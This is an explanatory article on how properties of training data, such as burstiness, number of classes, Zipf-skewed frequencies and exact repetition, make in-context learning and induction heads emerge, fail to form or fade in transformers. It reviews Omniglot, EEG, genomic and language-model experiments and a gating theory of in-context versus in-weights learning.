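# How training data makes in-context learning and induction heads emerge, fail to form, or fade

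## What are in-context learning and induction heads, and how does one test where they come from?

In-context learning (ICL) is a model's use of information in its current input to make a prediction, with no change to the model itself. For example, a language model may read three English words, each with its French translation, and then supply the French for a fourth. Researchers noticed the ability in OpenAI's language model GPT-2, and it became widely known with the company's later model GPT-3. Nobody had designed the network or its training objective to produce it. Since 2022 researchers have traced it to the training data, and in particular to a few statistics of those data, such as whether a word tends to recur soon after it first appears. Only some training data produce in-context learning, and in some cases the ability appears and then disappears as training continues.

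### How a transformer makes a prediction

The networks discussed here are transformers, which read a sequence of tokens (for text, words or pieces of words) and give, at each position, a probability to every token that could come next. These predictions depend on the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token and receives a penalty for each prediction, called the loss. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. It is close to zero if that probability was close to one, and 0.69 nats if it was one half. After each batch of predictions, training shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

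Each position in the network has a vector, a list of numbers to which successive layers add information. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a "query" from the vector there and compares it with the "key" computed from each vector up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position receives, and the shares add up to 1. The head then reads information from those positions, mixes it in proportion to the shares, and adds the result to the current vector. Most transformers also have MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which transform each position's vector separately.

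### Answers from the context and answers from the weights

The opposite of in-context learning is in-weights learning (IWL), in which a network predicts from associations that training has stored in its weights. Suppose a network trains on sequences of animals and code numbers, and each animal has the same number in every sequence: fox is 5, cat 7, dog 3, owl 2, hen 9. Each sequence ends with an animal whose number the network must give.

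| Sequence | Answer | What can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| fox 5, cat 7, cat 7, fox 5, fox … | 5 | context or weights |
| dax 3, wug 5, wug 5, dax 3, dax … | 3 | context only: "dax" and "wug" never occurred in training |
| cat 7, owl 2, dog 3, hen 9, fox … | 5 | weights only: the context has no fox |

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, drew the distinction in these terms and built a test for each strategy that the other can't solve, using handwritten characters instead of animals. Both strategies work equally well on sequences like the one in the top row, so a low training loss on them doesn't show which strategy the network has learned. Only sequences like those in the other rows can show that.

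"In-context learning" also has two senses in the literature, and much of the later disagreement depends on which one is meant. The first is few-shot performance, which is how often a model solves a new instance of a task after seeing several solved instances in the prompt. The second is not tied to a particular task. Tokens late in a text are easier to predict than tokens near its start because the model has more context, and the size of that improvement is a general measure of how much the model benefits from context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th, so an improvement is a negative number. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite sign, which is easier to read, and calls the quantity the token-loss difference. For example, if the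 average loss is 3.2 nats at token 50 and 2.8 at token 500, the difference is 0.4. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50.

The measure is convenient because it does not require choosing a task. However, it combines everything that context can help with, from recognising the topic to repeating a surname, and a model could in principle improve on one without improving on another. It also does not rank models by ability. Olsson and colleagues found nearly the same value in a two-layer network and in one with 13 billion parameters. The large model was better at every position, but it gained most of its lead within the first ten tokens, before the range that the measure covers.

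### The induction circuit

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described induction heads, which carry out one simple kind of in-context learning. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. For example, given "A B … A", it makes B more likely.

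It cannot do this alone. For example, suppose the network has read the sequence A B C A, in positions 1 to 4, and must now predict position 5.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and writes down which token stands there. The vector at position 2, which already held "B", now also holds "A came before". Position 3 likewise holds "C" and "B came before".
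2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 4 from the current token, A. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote. Position 2 carries "A came before", which matches, and so most of the attention goes there.
3. The induction head reads which token stands at position 2 and raises the score of that token, B, in the prediction for position 5.

Matching uses only the token before position 2, and copying uses only the token at position 2. A single layer of ordinary attention cannot do this, because the key at position 2 would contain "B" and nothing about the token before it. The circuit also does not depend on which tokens A and B are, so unlike a table of memorised word pairs, it works for tokens that never appeared next to each other in training.

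Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tested this account in two-layer networks and published the result alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He replaced each head's real attention pattern with the idealised one and measured how much of the damage from deleting the head this avoided. The idealised pattern avoided 99 per cent of the damage for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple pattern of exact one-token matches, plus some attention to the first token, avoided about 65 per cent, and adding matches on two preceding tokens avoided another 10 percentage points. Real induction heads therefore do more than the simple matching rule, and part of what they do has yet to be described. They can also be built in more than one way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a variant in which the earlier head passes along the position of the previous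 A, and the later head attends to the token one step to the right of it.

### Scoring a head

Identifying a circuit from the weights is feasible in very small networks but hard in larger ones, so researchers mostly identify induction heads by their behaviour. They feed the model a random sequence of tokens and then repeat it. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of attention it gives, from each repeated token, to the token that followed that token's earlier occurrence. The sequence is random because in ordinary text a head might attend to the right word just because the word was plausible.

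In the sequence K P T K P T, the token at position 4 is K, which also appeared at position 1, so the target is the position after that, position 2. The targets from positions 5 and 6 are positions 3 and 4. If a head puts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention on these three targets, its score is the average, 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over all positions so far would put 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 there and score about 0.21. This baseline shrinks quickly on longer sequences. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens, shown four times in a row.

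The prefix-matching score does not measure copying. A separate test measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether the head's output makes the token it attends to more likely to be predicted. The two scores can differ. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended across English, French and German versions of a sentence to the word that should come next. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. A few heads in the larger models match well but make the attended token less likely, so they do not count as induction heads.

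In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the top-scoring head in each of eight small open models scores between 0.869 and 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011. It is much less clear what these high scores imply for behaviour. In three of the models (two Pythia models and OPT-125M), deleting the top-scoring head hurt performance on a synthetic copying task significantly more than deleting random heads, but the effect was weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Deleting the MLP block in the same layer did as much harm or more. Models with a higher top score tended to show more in-context gain, but with only eight models the correlation (0.57) could easily be due to chance.

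### The phase change of 2022

Induction heads became famous when Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that they might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. The proposal also counted looser versions of these heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones. The researchers examined 34 models at successive points in training: small ones of one to six layers, with and without MLPs; a series from 13 million to 13 billion parameters; and a few with a modified architecture.

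In-context learning appeared abruptly in every model with more than one layer. The token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats before a short stretch of early training, rose to about 0.4 nats during it, and stayed there. Over the same stretch, high prefix-matching scores appeared and the loss curve showed a visible bump. The authors called this the phase change and placed it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, which is the first one or two per cent of training for the large models, though in their technical notes they give 1 to 3 billion for the small models. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, showed none of these changes.

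In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. One would expect this error from a mechanism that copies whatever followed the previous occurrence of a word.

Coincidence in time is still only coincidence, and so the authors intervened. They altered the architecture so that each head could blend a position's key with the key of its left-hand neighbour:

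new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

where training sets s, a number between 0 and 1. This hands the network the work of the previous-token head for free. If induction is what produces the jump, a one-layer model should now make it, and it did. Two-layer models made it earlier than before.

They also deleted heads one at a time in the small trained models, which is called ablation. In small attention-only models, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the phase change to the end of training. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because, without MLPs, the prediction is almost a sum of separate contributions from the heads, so removing one head reveals what it contributed. With MLPs the contributions interact, and they considered their ablations of those models only suggestive on whether induction heads account for most of the in-context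 learning.

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the large models. Their case there rests on timing, on a handful of heads that perform abstract tasks as well as copying, and on resemblance to the small models. The timing is coarse, since they had 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, compared with 200 of each small one. The evidence would also fit a common cause, in which the phase change is when a network first learns to make heads in different layers work together, and induction heads are one of several results. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and graded their evidence for large models as correlational. Sahin and colleagues have since challenged the broad claim by training a language model with little incentive to copy.

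### Why one has to retrain

Even if ablation showed conclusively that all of a finished model's in-context learning depends on one head, it would not show what in the training data led that head to form, or whether the model would have developed the same ability another way without it. The model may also have lost abilities that it had halfway through training, and inspecting only the finished model would miss them.

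Comparing additional finished models is of limited help, because nearly all of them learned from human text. Human text is bursty, meaning that a word which has just occurred is likely to occur again soon. It also contains many repeated phrases, and has a few very common words and a long tail of rare ones. These properties occur together in every large corpus, so we cannot learn which of them mattered by surveying existing language models. Olsson and colleagues did retrain their small models on books alone and saw the same phase change, but books differ from web pages in many ways at once and probably share the properties at issue. Apart from that check, all models trained on a given dataset received the same tokens in the same order, so their agreement on timing is weaker evidence than 34 independent runs would be.

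In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Because people do specify the training data, they can test how the data affect what the model learns. The experimenter keeps the architecture, objective and length of training fixed, changes one statistic of the data, trains a new network from scratch, and tests the result.

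Suppose two datasets contain the same animals and codes, and each animal appears equally often in both. In one dataset the appearances are scattered evenly. In the other they are clumped, so a sequence with one fox usually contains more. The experimenter trains identical networks, one on each dataset, then tests both on the same sequences from the table. If only the network trained on clumped data can give the code for "dax", the clumping made the difference. The experimenter can then look for heads with high prefix-matching scores in both networks and ablate them to find out whether the new behaviour depends on an induction circuit or something else. Knowing what the data produced requires both the behavioural test and the circuit test, because their results can disagree.

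Chan and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on images and labels. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied how often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat, and checked whether induction heads formed. Sahin and colleagues used a similar method, but left the text unchanged and excluded certain tokens from the loss.

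The method has some difficulties. Two training runs on identical data can produce slightly different networks, so confirming a small effect takes several runs. It is also hard to change one statistic of the data without changing another. With a fixed amount of training, for example, adding more kinds of animal means that the network sees each kind less often, and either change could affect its behaviour. Artificial data make it easier to vary statistics separately, but they are less like real language. Because each setting of each statistic requires training a new network, most of the experiments use networks far smaller than the language models that prompted the question.

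## Which features of training data make a transformer learn from its context?

Chan and colleagues suspected that language models learn from context because text is bursty, contains many rare words, and uses the same word with different meanings in different places. Standard datasets for training image classifiers lack these properties, since each class usually appears at a steady rate and keeps one label. The researchers therefore built the properties into a dataset of labelled images, one at a time.

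### The Omniglot experiment

The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from various alphabets, with 20 handwritten examples of each. A training sequence has eight images, each followed by its label (a whole number), and ends with a ninth image, the query. The network must predict the query's label, and only that prediction counts toward the loss.

Each character keeps the same label in every training sequence. Earlier researchers had trained networks to learn from context by reassigning the labels in every sequence, which makes memorising them useless. Here, a network could solve the training task perfectly by memorising every label, without using the context.

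There are two kinds of training sequence. In a bursty sequence, three of the eight context images belong to the query's class. Three more belong to a second class, so that the network can't find the answer by picking the most common label without looking at the images. In a non-bursty sequence, all the images are random draws from the whole collection. With 1,600 classes, the query's class appears in the context of only about one in 200 such sequences, so the context is almost always useless for labeling the query.

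The transformer had 12 layers and about 830,000 weights. A small image network, trained along with it, turned each picture into a vector. Chan and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps and repeated each condition three or five times. They then gave the trained networks two tests:

- **In-context learning.** The context shows two characters that never occurred in training, four times each. One has the label 0 and the other the label 1, assigned at random for each sequence, and the query is a new drawing of one of them. The score compares only the network's outputs for 0 and 1, so chance is 1/2. Both labels belonged to other characters during training, and the network has to set those associations aside.
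- **In-weights learning.** All the characters are familiar and have their training labels, but the query's class is missing from the context. The network has to choose among all the labels it learned, so chance is usually about 1/1,600.

### Burstiness and the number of classes

The larger the share of bursty sequences in training, the better the networks did on the in-context test and the worse they did on the in-weights test. This is plausibly because a network that can look up the answer in a bursty sequence already has a loss near zero there, so also memorising the label would barely lower it. In non-bursty sequences, the network can lower its loss only by memorising.

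Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated this experiment with thirteen kinds of network. None of them learned from context when no training sequences were bursty. When half were bursty, the average accuracy of a small transformer with the design of Meta's Llama 2 peaked at 0.77 on new characters and then fell to 0.62 by the end of training (later sections deal with such losses). Its accuracy reached about 0.9 when nine in ten sequences were bursty, and 0.94 when all of them were. These averages include runs with poorly chosen training settings, so a well-tuned network would probably do better.

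Chan and colleagues next kept nine in ten sequences bursty and varied the number of classes. As the number rose from 100 to 1,600, in-context learning improved and in-weights learning got worse. The trend continued when they rotated and mirrored the characters to make 12,800 classes, but the increase in classes may not be the only cause. A letter such as O looks the same after rotation, so the network saw nearly identical images with different labels, which encourages in-context learning for a separate reason described below.

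The number of classes matters partly because a network has to meet a class many times to memorise it, but can learn to look answers up in the context from any bursty sequence, whatever classes it contains. Going from 100 to 1,600 classes makes each class 16 times rarer but leaves the amount of practice at looking up unchanged. Even when Chan and colleagues compared networks after equal numbers of encounters with each class, the one trained on 1,600 classes was much slower to memorise. This may be because memorising answers does less to reduce a network's error when it can already find most of them in the context.

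Chan and colleagues concluded that burstiness and a large number of classes are both necessary for in-context learning. The context rarely contains the answer without burstiness, and if there are too few classes, the network can memorise them all before it learns to use the context, which leaves little loss to reduce. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, found the same pattern in a close copy of the experiment. When nine in ten sequences were bursty, their networks showed no in-context learning with 200, 400 or 600 classes. It appeared with 1,000 classes but sometimes failed, and it became stable only with more classes.

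### Changing labels and varied drawings

Chan and colleagues also imitated words with several meanings by giving each character several possible labels. For each sequence, they picked one of a character's labels at random and used it every time the character appeared, much as a word usually keeps one meaning within a text. The more labels each character had, the better the networks learned from context.

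With this change, a network that relies on memory alone can't get its loss below a certain level. Suppose each character has four equally likely labels. The network can do no better than give each of the four a probability of 1/4, for a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. In a bursty sequence, the context shows which label is in use, so a network that uses the context can bring its loss down to zero. More training doesn't remove this advantage, whereas with fixed labels a network that relies on memory eventually does just as well.

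The last change was to how much the drawings within a class varied. In the easiest version, each class was the same image every time. Harder versions added random noise to that image, and the hardest used all 20 drawings of each character. Chan and colleagues were surprised that more variation improved in-context learning, even though the network then had to recognise that two different drawings showed the same character. Variation also made memorising harder, and it hurt memorising more. They note that both kinds of learning suffer if the drawings become too hard to recognise.

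The changes to classes, labels and drawings in these experiments therefore all make memorising less effective. Bratulić and colleagues argue that this matters more than the number of classes. With 200, 400 and 600 classes, where networks had failed to learn from context, they gave the query a random wrong label in 20 per cent of the training sequences. In bursty sequences, they gave the matching context images the same wrong label, so the network could still find the expected answer in the context. In-context learning then appeared even with 200 classes. It failed to appear when they replaced the untrained image network with one that had already learned to recognise images, because memorising had become too easy.

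So a large number of classes seems neither strictly necessary nor sufficient. It is one of several ways to keep memorised answers from removing most of the loss early in training. The pretrained image network apparently helped memorisation more than in-context learning, even though good image vectors should make it easier to match the query with similar images in the context.

### Do other architectures respond to the same data?

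Chan and colleagues gave the same data to a simple recurrent network and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design that was common in language processing before transformers. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Unlike an attention head, it cannot go back to the third image when it reaches the query, so its summary must already contain the relevant information.

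They tried each design with 2 and 12 layers and 15 combinations of training settings. None of the recurrent networks did better than chance on the in-context test, while many of the transformers did. The transformers were also at least as good at in-weights learning, so the recurrent networks were not simply memorising instead. The 12-layer LSTM was a quarter smaller than the transformer (about 630,000 weights to 830,000), but that seems unlikely to explain a complete failure. Chan and colleagues concluded that in-context learning needs both the right data and the right architecture.

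This turned out to be too strong as a claim about what recurrent networks can do. In the larger search by Lee and colleagues, three kinds of recurrent network learned from context in their best runs when 90 or 100 per cent of the sequences were bursty, and one of them did so at 50 per cent. On average they still failed, and Lee and colleagues attributed the successes to lucky training settings. Some newer designs that don't use standard attention did much better. Mamba, for example, also carries a summary forward, but what it keeps depends on each new item, and it learned from context consistently at 90 per cent. RetNet had done well on tasks that could be solved only from context, but here, where memorising was also an option, it mostly memorised and learned from context in just 2 of 108 runs.

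Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, went further and removed both attention and recurrence. Their simplest network was a plain MLP that receives the whole context as a single input. Instead of images, they used points in eight-dimensional space, grouped into clusters, each with one of 32 fixed labels. The main comparison used 2,048 clusters. Each context held four points from each of two clusters, and the query came from one of those two. With enough computation, the MLP reached nearly zero loss, as the transformer did. Before that, its loss stayed for a while at the level that results from giving equal probability to the two labels in the context. It had apparently learned by then that the answer was one of those labels, but not how to tell which.

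As the number of clusters increased, the MLP, the transformer and a third design called the MLP-Mixer all switched from memorising to in-context learning. The plain MLP needed somewhat more clusters to switch than the other two. The number of classes therefore has this effect even in models without attention.

These networks had an easier task than Chan's, however. The query's cluster was always in the context, the training data was unlimited, and the points were much simpler than drawings. In a separate task, fitting a linear function to the examples, the plain MLP failed completely with more than 26 examples, although the Mixer did not. Tong and Pehlevan say they don't know how such networks would compare with transformers on large, realistic problems.

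The transformer's advantage is clearer on harder material. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks shown a set of strings from an artificial language could produce more strings from the same language. Transformers learned to do this well, while LSTMs and several other designs did worse. Building specialised attention heads into recurrent and convolutional networks made them better both at this task and at predicting ordinary text. Attention seems to make in-context learning much easier to acquire without being required for it.

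### When burstiness is not enough

Omniglot characters are black-and-white line drawings and fairly easy to tell apart. Bratulić and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on three harder image collections: CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories), Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and DTD (textures). They kept the same proportion of bursty sequences, nine in ten, but in-context learning did not emerge on any of the three collections.

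They traced the failure to how the induction circuit forms. Here the previous-token head has to copy information about each image to the position of its label, and the induction head has to match images that are similar rather than identical. Neither head reduces the loss on its own, because the induction head needs the copied information to match against, and that information is useful only once the induction head can find the right image. The network can overcome this with simple drawings because it can recognise similar ones early in training, but similarity between photographs is itself hard to learn.

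If this is right, making similarity trivial to detect should help. Bratulić and colleagues therefore replaced the three context images of the query's class with exact copies of the query image. In-context learning appeared on all three collections. The tests used new classes and different images of each class, so the networks had learned to do more than spot identical images. In a smaller transformer with three layers and one head per layer, trained on Omniglot, the previous-token head formed only when the training sequences contained exact copies.

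The apparent conflict with Chan's finding that varied drawings help probably comes from differences in the rest of training. In Chan's easiest condition, the context images were also exact copies of the query, but in-context learning was at its weakest. Chan's network saw the same single image of a class in every sequence, so memorising became as easy as matching. Bratulić's network saw an exact copy within a sequence but different images of that class in other sequences, which made matching easy while memorising stayed hard. Text naturally has this combination, because a repeated word is usually the same token both times while the words around it change from one text to another. Bratulić and colleagues counted repeated phrases in Wikipedia and two collections of web text and found that even phrases of 20 tokens recur within a stretch of 2,048 tokens.

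They also claim that burstiness is unnecessary with exact copies, because one copy in the context can be enough. The evidence for this is less secure, because according to the main text and a caption there, one copy was enough on Omniglot, but according to a caption in the appendix, it was not. Even if one copy is enough, the claim depends on a narrow use of the word "burstiness", since a context that contains the query's class once is still far more helpful than a random one.

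Their most demanding test used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. Volunteers imagined movements, such as moving a hand or a foot, and the network had to identify which one. They trained the network on four datasets and tested it on a fifth, with three examples of each of three classes in the context. Chance accuracy was about 33 per cent.

| Training sequences | BNCI | HGD | Zhou |
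|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty | 33.5% | 33.2% | 33.8% |
| Bursty, some labels swapped | 35.2% | 34.8% | 38.8% |
| Bursty, some labels swapped, exact copies | 37.6% | 39.7% | 47.7% |

Burstiness alone again did not help. The full recipe improved accuracy on all three datasets, but accuracy on BNCI was only four or five percentage points above chance. The researchers also chose the length of training and the amount of copying and label swapping separately for each test dataset, which may make the results look better than they would be on a new one. They did not report results for exact copies without label swapping, so we can't tell how much copies alone would help. The experiment supports the direction of the effect, but the model is still some way from being a usable EEG classifier.

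### Genomes, proteins and chess

Researchers have also looked for in-context learning in models of other natural sequences, without designing the data to produce it. Breslow, Mishra and Revsine (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, studied Evo2, a large model trained mainly to predict the next letter of DNA. They gave it puzzles written in DNA letters, and its performance rose by about the same amount each time the number of examples doubled. Language models showed the same pattern on the same puzzles.

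Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*. They used 100 rules that each turn one string of eight binary digits into another. For example, one rule reverses the string, so 10110101 becomes 10101101. They translated the strings into the symbols of each kind of data. For a protein model, two randomly chosen amino acids stood for 0 and 1. As a control, they shuffled the outputs among the examples, which keeps the symbols the same but destroys the rule. A model that did better with the correct pairs must have used the relation between input and output.

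Models of language, genomes, proteins, images, time series and integer sequences all passed this test. A chess model did not, and a music model showed only a weak effect once it had many examples. The results count against any explanation that depends on something unique to human language. They are compatible with Chan's account, since burstiness and rare items also occur in other natural data. But the researchers mostly tested existing models and did not alter the training data, so the results don't confirm that account or show which property chess games lack.

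### From repetition to degrees of similarity

In the Omniglot experiments, the query's class is either in the context or absent from it. Real examples are rarely so clear-cut. A sentence to be translated may share a phrase with one earlier sentence, a topic with another and nothing with a third. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) instead used a scale of similarity between the context and the target.

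They didn't train networks from scratch. They took four language models, with between 1 and 8 billion weights, and trained them further on translation from English, on turning questions into database queries, and on a related task in several languages. Most of the training prompts contained up to five solved examples before the one to solve. The researchers compared three ways of choosing these examples:

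- **Random examples.** The models did about equally well however similar the test examples were to the target. When a very similar example was available, they did worse than models trained with no examples at all. Their ability to use the context declined steadily as training went on.
- **The most similar examples.** The models made good use of similar examples, but in most settings they did poorly when the test context contained none. They also learned less of the task in their weights.
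- **A mixture.** Some prompts had only random examples, some had only similar ones, and some had one example chosen for its similarity among random ones. Some also contained a paraphrase of the target with the correct answer. These models did well, or close to the best, across the whole range.

The random condition closely resembles Chan's non-bursty data and had a similar effect, even though these models could already learn from context at the start. In the second condition, every example is relevant, so a model can often do well by copying from any of them, a possibility the Omniglot experiments did not examine. Malu and colleagues tested for this by putting a paraphrase of the target in the context and shuffling the translations, so that the paraphrase was paired with another sentence's translation. A model that matches by similarity should give that translation, even though it is wrong.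 Models trained only with similar examples more often copied from one of the other examples. The increase was mild, and the researchers describe the shuffled prompts as a stress test, since no user would write them.

Chan's bursty sequences happened to avoid this problem because they always included three images of a second class, so a network that copied a label without comparing the images would often be wrong. Chan and colleagues added the second class to block a shortcut, but the results of Malu and colleagues suggest that it may also have helped the networks learn to choose between examples. Training Chan's network from scratch on a graded scale of similarity would show whether the same mixture also helps the ability form, but no one has yet done this.

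## Can one model both memorise common items and learn rare ones from context?

In most of the Omniglot experiments described so far, every character was equally common, and Stephanie Chan and colleagues found that networks that learned to use the context memorised less. Language models do both. The same model can recall the capital of France and use a word that the user has just invented. Chan and colleagues suspected that this is because some words are far more common than others. A network could memorise the few words that make up much of any text, while the many rare ones would keep the context useful.

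### A skewed version of the Omniglot experiment

To test this, they drew the characters from a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of a class depends on its rank:

p(rank x) ∝ 1/x^α

The Zipf exponent α sets how skewed the class frequencies are. At 0, all classes are equally common. At 1, the second most common class appears half as often as the first, and the third appears a third as often. At 2, these fractions are a quarter and a ninth. Chan and colleagues used 12,800 classes, made 90% of sequences bursty, and tried exponents from 0 to 3 with three training runs each. They averaged accuracy over steps 400,000 to 500,000, and tested in-weights learning separately on the ten most common classes and on the rest.

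A class's share of the data is 1/x^α divided by the sum of that quantity over all the classes. At exponent 1, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/12,800, or about 10.03, so the most common class gets about 10 per cent of the data. The first ten terms add up to 2.93, so the top ten classes get 29 per cent.

| Exponent | Commonest class | Ten commonest | All classes outside the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
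| 0 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 92% |
| 1 | 10% | 29% | 25% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 83% | 99.6% | under 0.0001% |

With no skew, the networks learned from context but memorised nothing. With exponent 1, they did well on new characters in context and also remembered the ten most common classes. With more skew than that, they did not learn from context. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), which also studied how skew affects when in-context learning fades, found no in-context learning at exponent 2 either. This may be because, at that exponent, a network that has memorised the 1,000 most common classes can answer all but about one query in 1,800 from memory (see the table), so it gains little from using the context.

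At exponent 3, even memory for the ten most common classes got worse. The top three classes make up 97 per cent of the data at this exponent, and the tenth appears only once in about 1,200 draws, compared with once in 100 at exponent 1.

Averaged over the remaining 12,790 classes, memory was at chance at every exponent. This doesn't show where memory stops, because memorising the hundred classes after the top ten would have raised a network's average by less than one percentage point.

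The networks trained at exponent 1 had both abilities, but they used the context less reliably than the main result suggests. When Chan and colleagues scored the in-context test over all possible labels, instead of only 0 and 1, these networks did relatively poorly because they often gave a label that was not in the context. They were still clearly above chance, and the test was hard, since 0 and 1 were the labels of the two most common characters in training.

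Chan and colleagues cautioned that the best exponent might depend on the training regime. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that the balance at exponent 1 is fragile. Its 12-layer transformer scored 84 per cent on in-context learning and 65 per cent on in-weights learning. With four layers, in-context learning fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. The same happened when the 12-layer model used a larger network to turn the images into vectors, while in-weights learning rose to between 72 and 80 per cent. Even widening the transformer's vectors from 64 numbers to 72 lowered in-context learning to 51 per cent. Luck in individual training runs may explain part of this last drop, but the other changes also lowered in-context learning.

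### A gate between two predictors

Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, offered a theory of when each kind of learning wins. (This is a different Chan from the lead author of the Omniglot study.) Their simplified model has three parts:

- **An in-weight predictor, g.** This is a table with a row for every possible query. Each row stores estimated probabilities for the labels, and the context plays no part.
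- **An in-context predictor, h.** It compares the query with each item in the context and averages their labels, with more weight on the more similar items. It works like a simplified induction head.
- **A gate.** For each combination of query and context, the gate sets how much each predictor contributes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

prediction = gate × g + (1 − gate) × h

The in-weight predictor improves each time its query comes up. If there are C possible labels and the query has come up N times, then its loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by about

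(C − 1)/2 × ln N / N

With ten labels, this is about 1.0 nats after 10 encounters, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000.

The error of the in-context predictor depends on what the context contains. If no context item has the right label, h gives that label only a tiny minimum probability, ε, which the model includes to keep the loss finite. With ε = 0.001, the loss is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If some items are relevant, the loss is much lower, but the irrelevant ones still receive some weight, because the model limits how sharply h can separate similar items from dissimilar ones. For a context of L items, k of them irrelevant, the loss is at least

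k(1 − εC) / (k + (L − k)e^(2√B)) + ε(C − 1)

where B is the limit on sharpness. Chan and colleagues illustrate the theory with L = 8, C = 10 and B = 1. If five of the eight items are irrelevant, as in the bursty Omniglot sequences, the loss can't fall below about 0.19 nats however long training lasts. The in-weight predictor gets below that after a little more than 100 encounters, provided that the labels are consistent.

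The theory offers a simple explanation for the Zipf result. Suppose memory predicts better than context after 100 encounters with a class, though the true number for 12,800 labels would be much larger. With a Zipf exponent of 1, the most common class reaches 100 encounters after about 1,000 queries, but the class halfway down the frequency ranking takes about 6.4 million. Between those points, the best policy is to use memory for common classes and context for rare ones.

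More training data can therefore also erase in-context learning. If the set of classes is fixed, the network eventually sees each rare class often enough to memorise it, while the irrelevant items in the context cause as much error as before. Memorisation depends on how many times the network has seen a class, so a class that is rare relative to others can still pass the threshold.

Context can keep its advantage over memory, however. It did when Stephanie Chan's group gave each character several labels, because the character's label stayed the same within a sequence. If the label is chosen independently for each appearance, memory does better. Suppose a class has two labels and the less common one appears 10 per cent of the time. Predicting the more common label from memory is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but copying the label from a single example is wrong 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent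 of the time, because copying fails whenever exactly one of the two appearances has the less common label.

To work, the gate has to learn during training which predictor will do better on new data. Bryan Chan and colleagues point out that each training sequence is new data when the model first predicts it. They proved that if standard gradient methods update the gate and the predictors using the losses on these first predictions, the average loss approaches that of the best fixed combination. The proof treats the predictors as separate parts, whereas in a transformer they share weights and may interfere with each other. It also doesn't address how hard the in-context predictor is to learn, so the theory is mainly about which strategy wins once both are available.

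### Checks on trained networks

Bryan Chan's group tested the theory on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. The items were noisy points in a 64-dimensional space. Five common classes made up 90 per cent of the data, and five rare classes made up the rest. Each context held one labelled point, which belonged to the query's class 90 per cent of the time. They varied the number of training examples from 64 to about a million and repeated each condition five times.

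They also trained two reference transformers, one only on relevant contexts and the other only on irrelevant ones, to estimate how well each strategy could do alone. To see which strategy the main transformer was using, they swapped labels within the common classes and within the rare classes, so that memory would give the wrong answer.

As the number of examples grew, the in-weight reference caught up with the in-context one, and the main transformer stopped using the context at about the same point. It stopped sooner for the common classes, so for a while it used memory for them and the context for rare ones, as the theory predicts. In-context learning lasted longer with 95 rare classes instead of five, and it did not disappear when the points were noisy enough to make memorising unreliable.

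In an Omniglot version with 20 common and 1,603 rare characters, the transformer learned to use the context for the rare characters but later lost the ability, and it never learned to do so for the common ones. Each rare character had appeared about 200 times after 100,000 training steps, while each common one had appeared that often within about 200 steps. This fits the idea that the transformer had memorised the common characters before in-context learning had time to form.

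Some results do not fit the theory. With very noisy Omniglot images, the in-weight reference never did better than the in-context one, yet the main transformer still lost its in-context learning as the data grew. It is also unclear what the theory predicts when both strategies can be perfect. When every context was relevant and there was no noise, in-context learning survived millions of steps on the artificial points but weakened on Omniglot. The researchers suspect that the outcome depends on how hard each strategy is to learn, but they could not measure that difficulty well enough to check.

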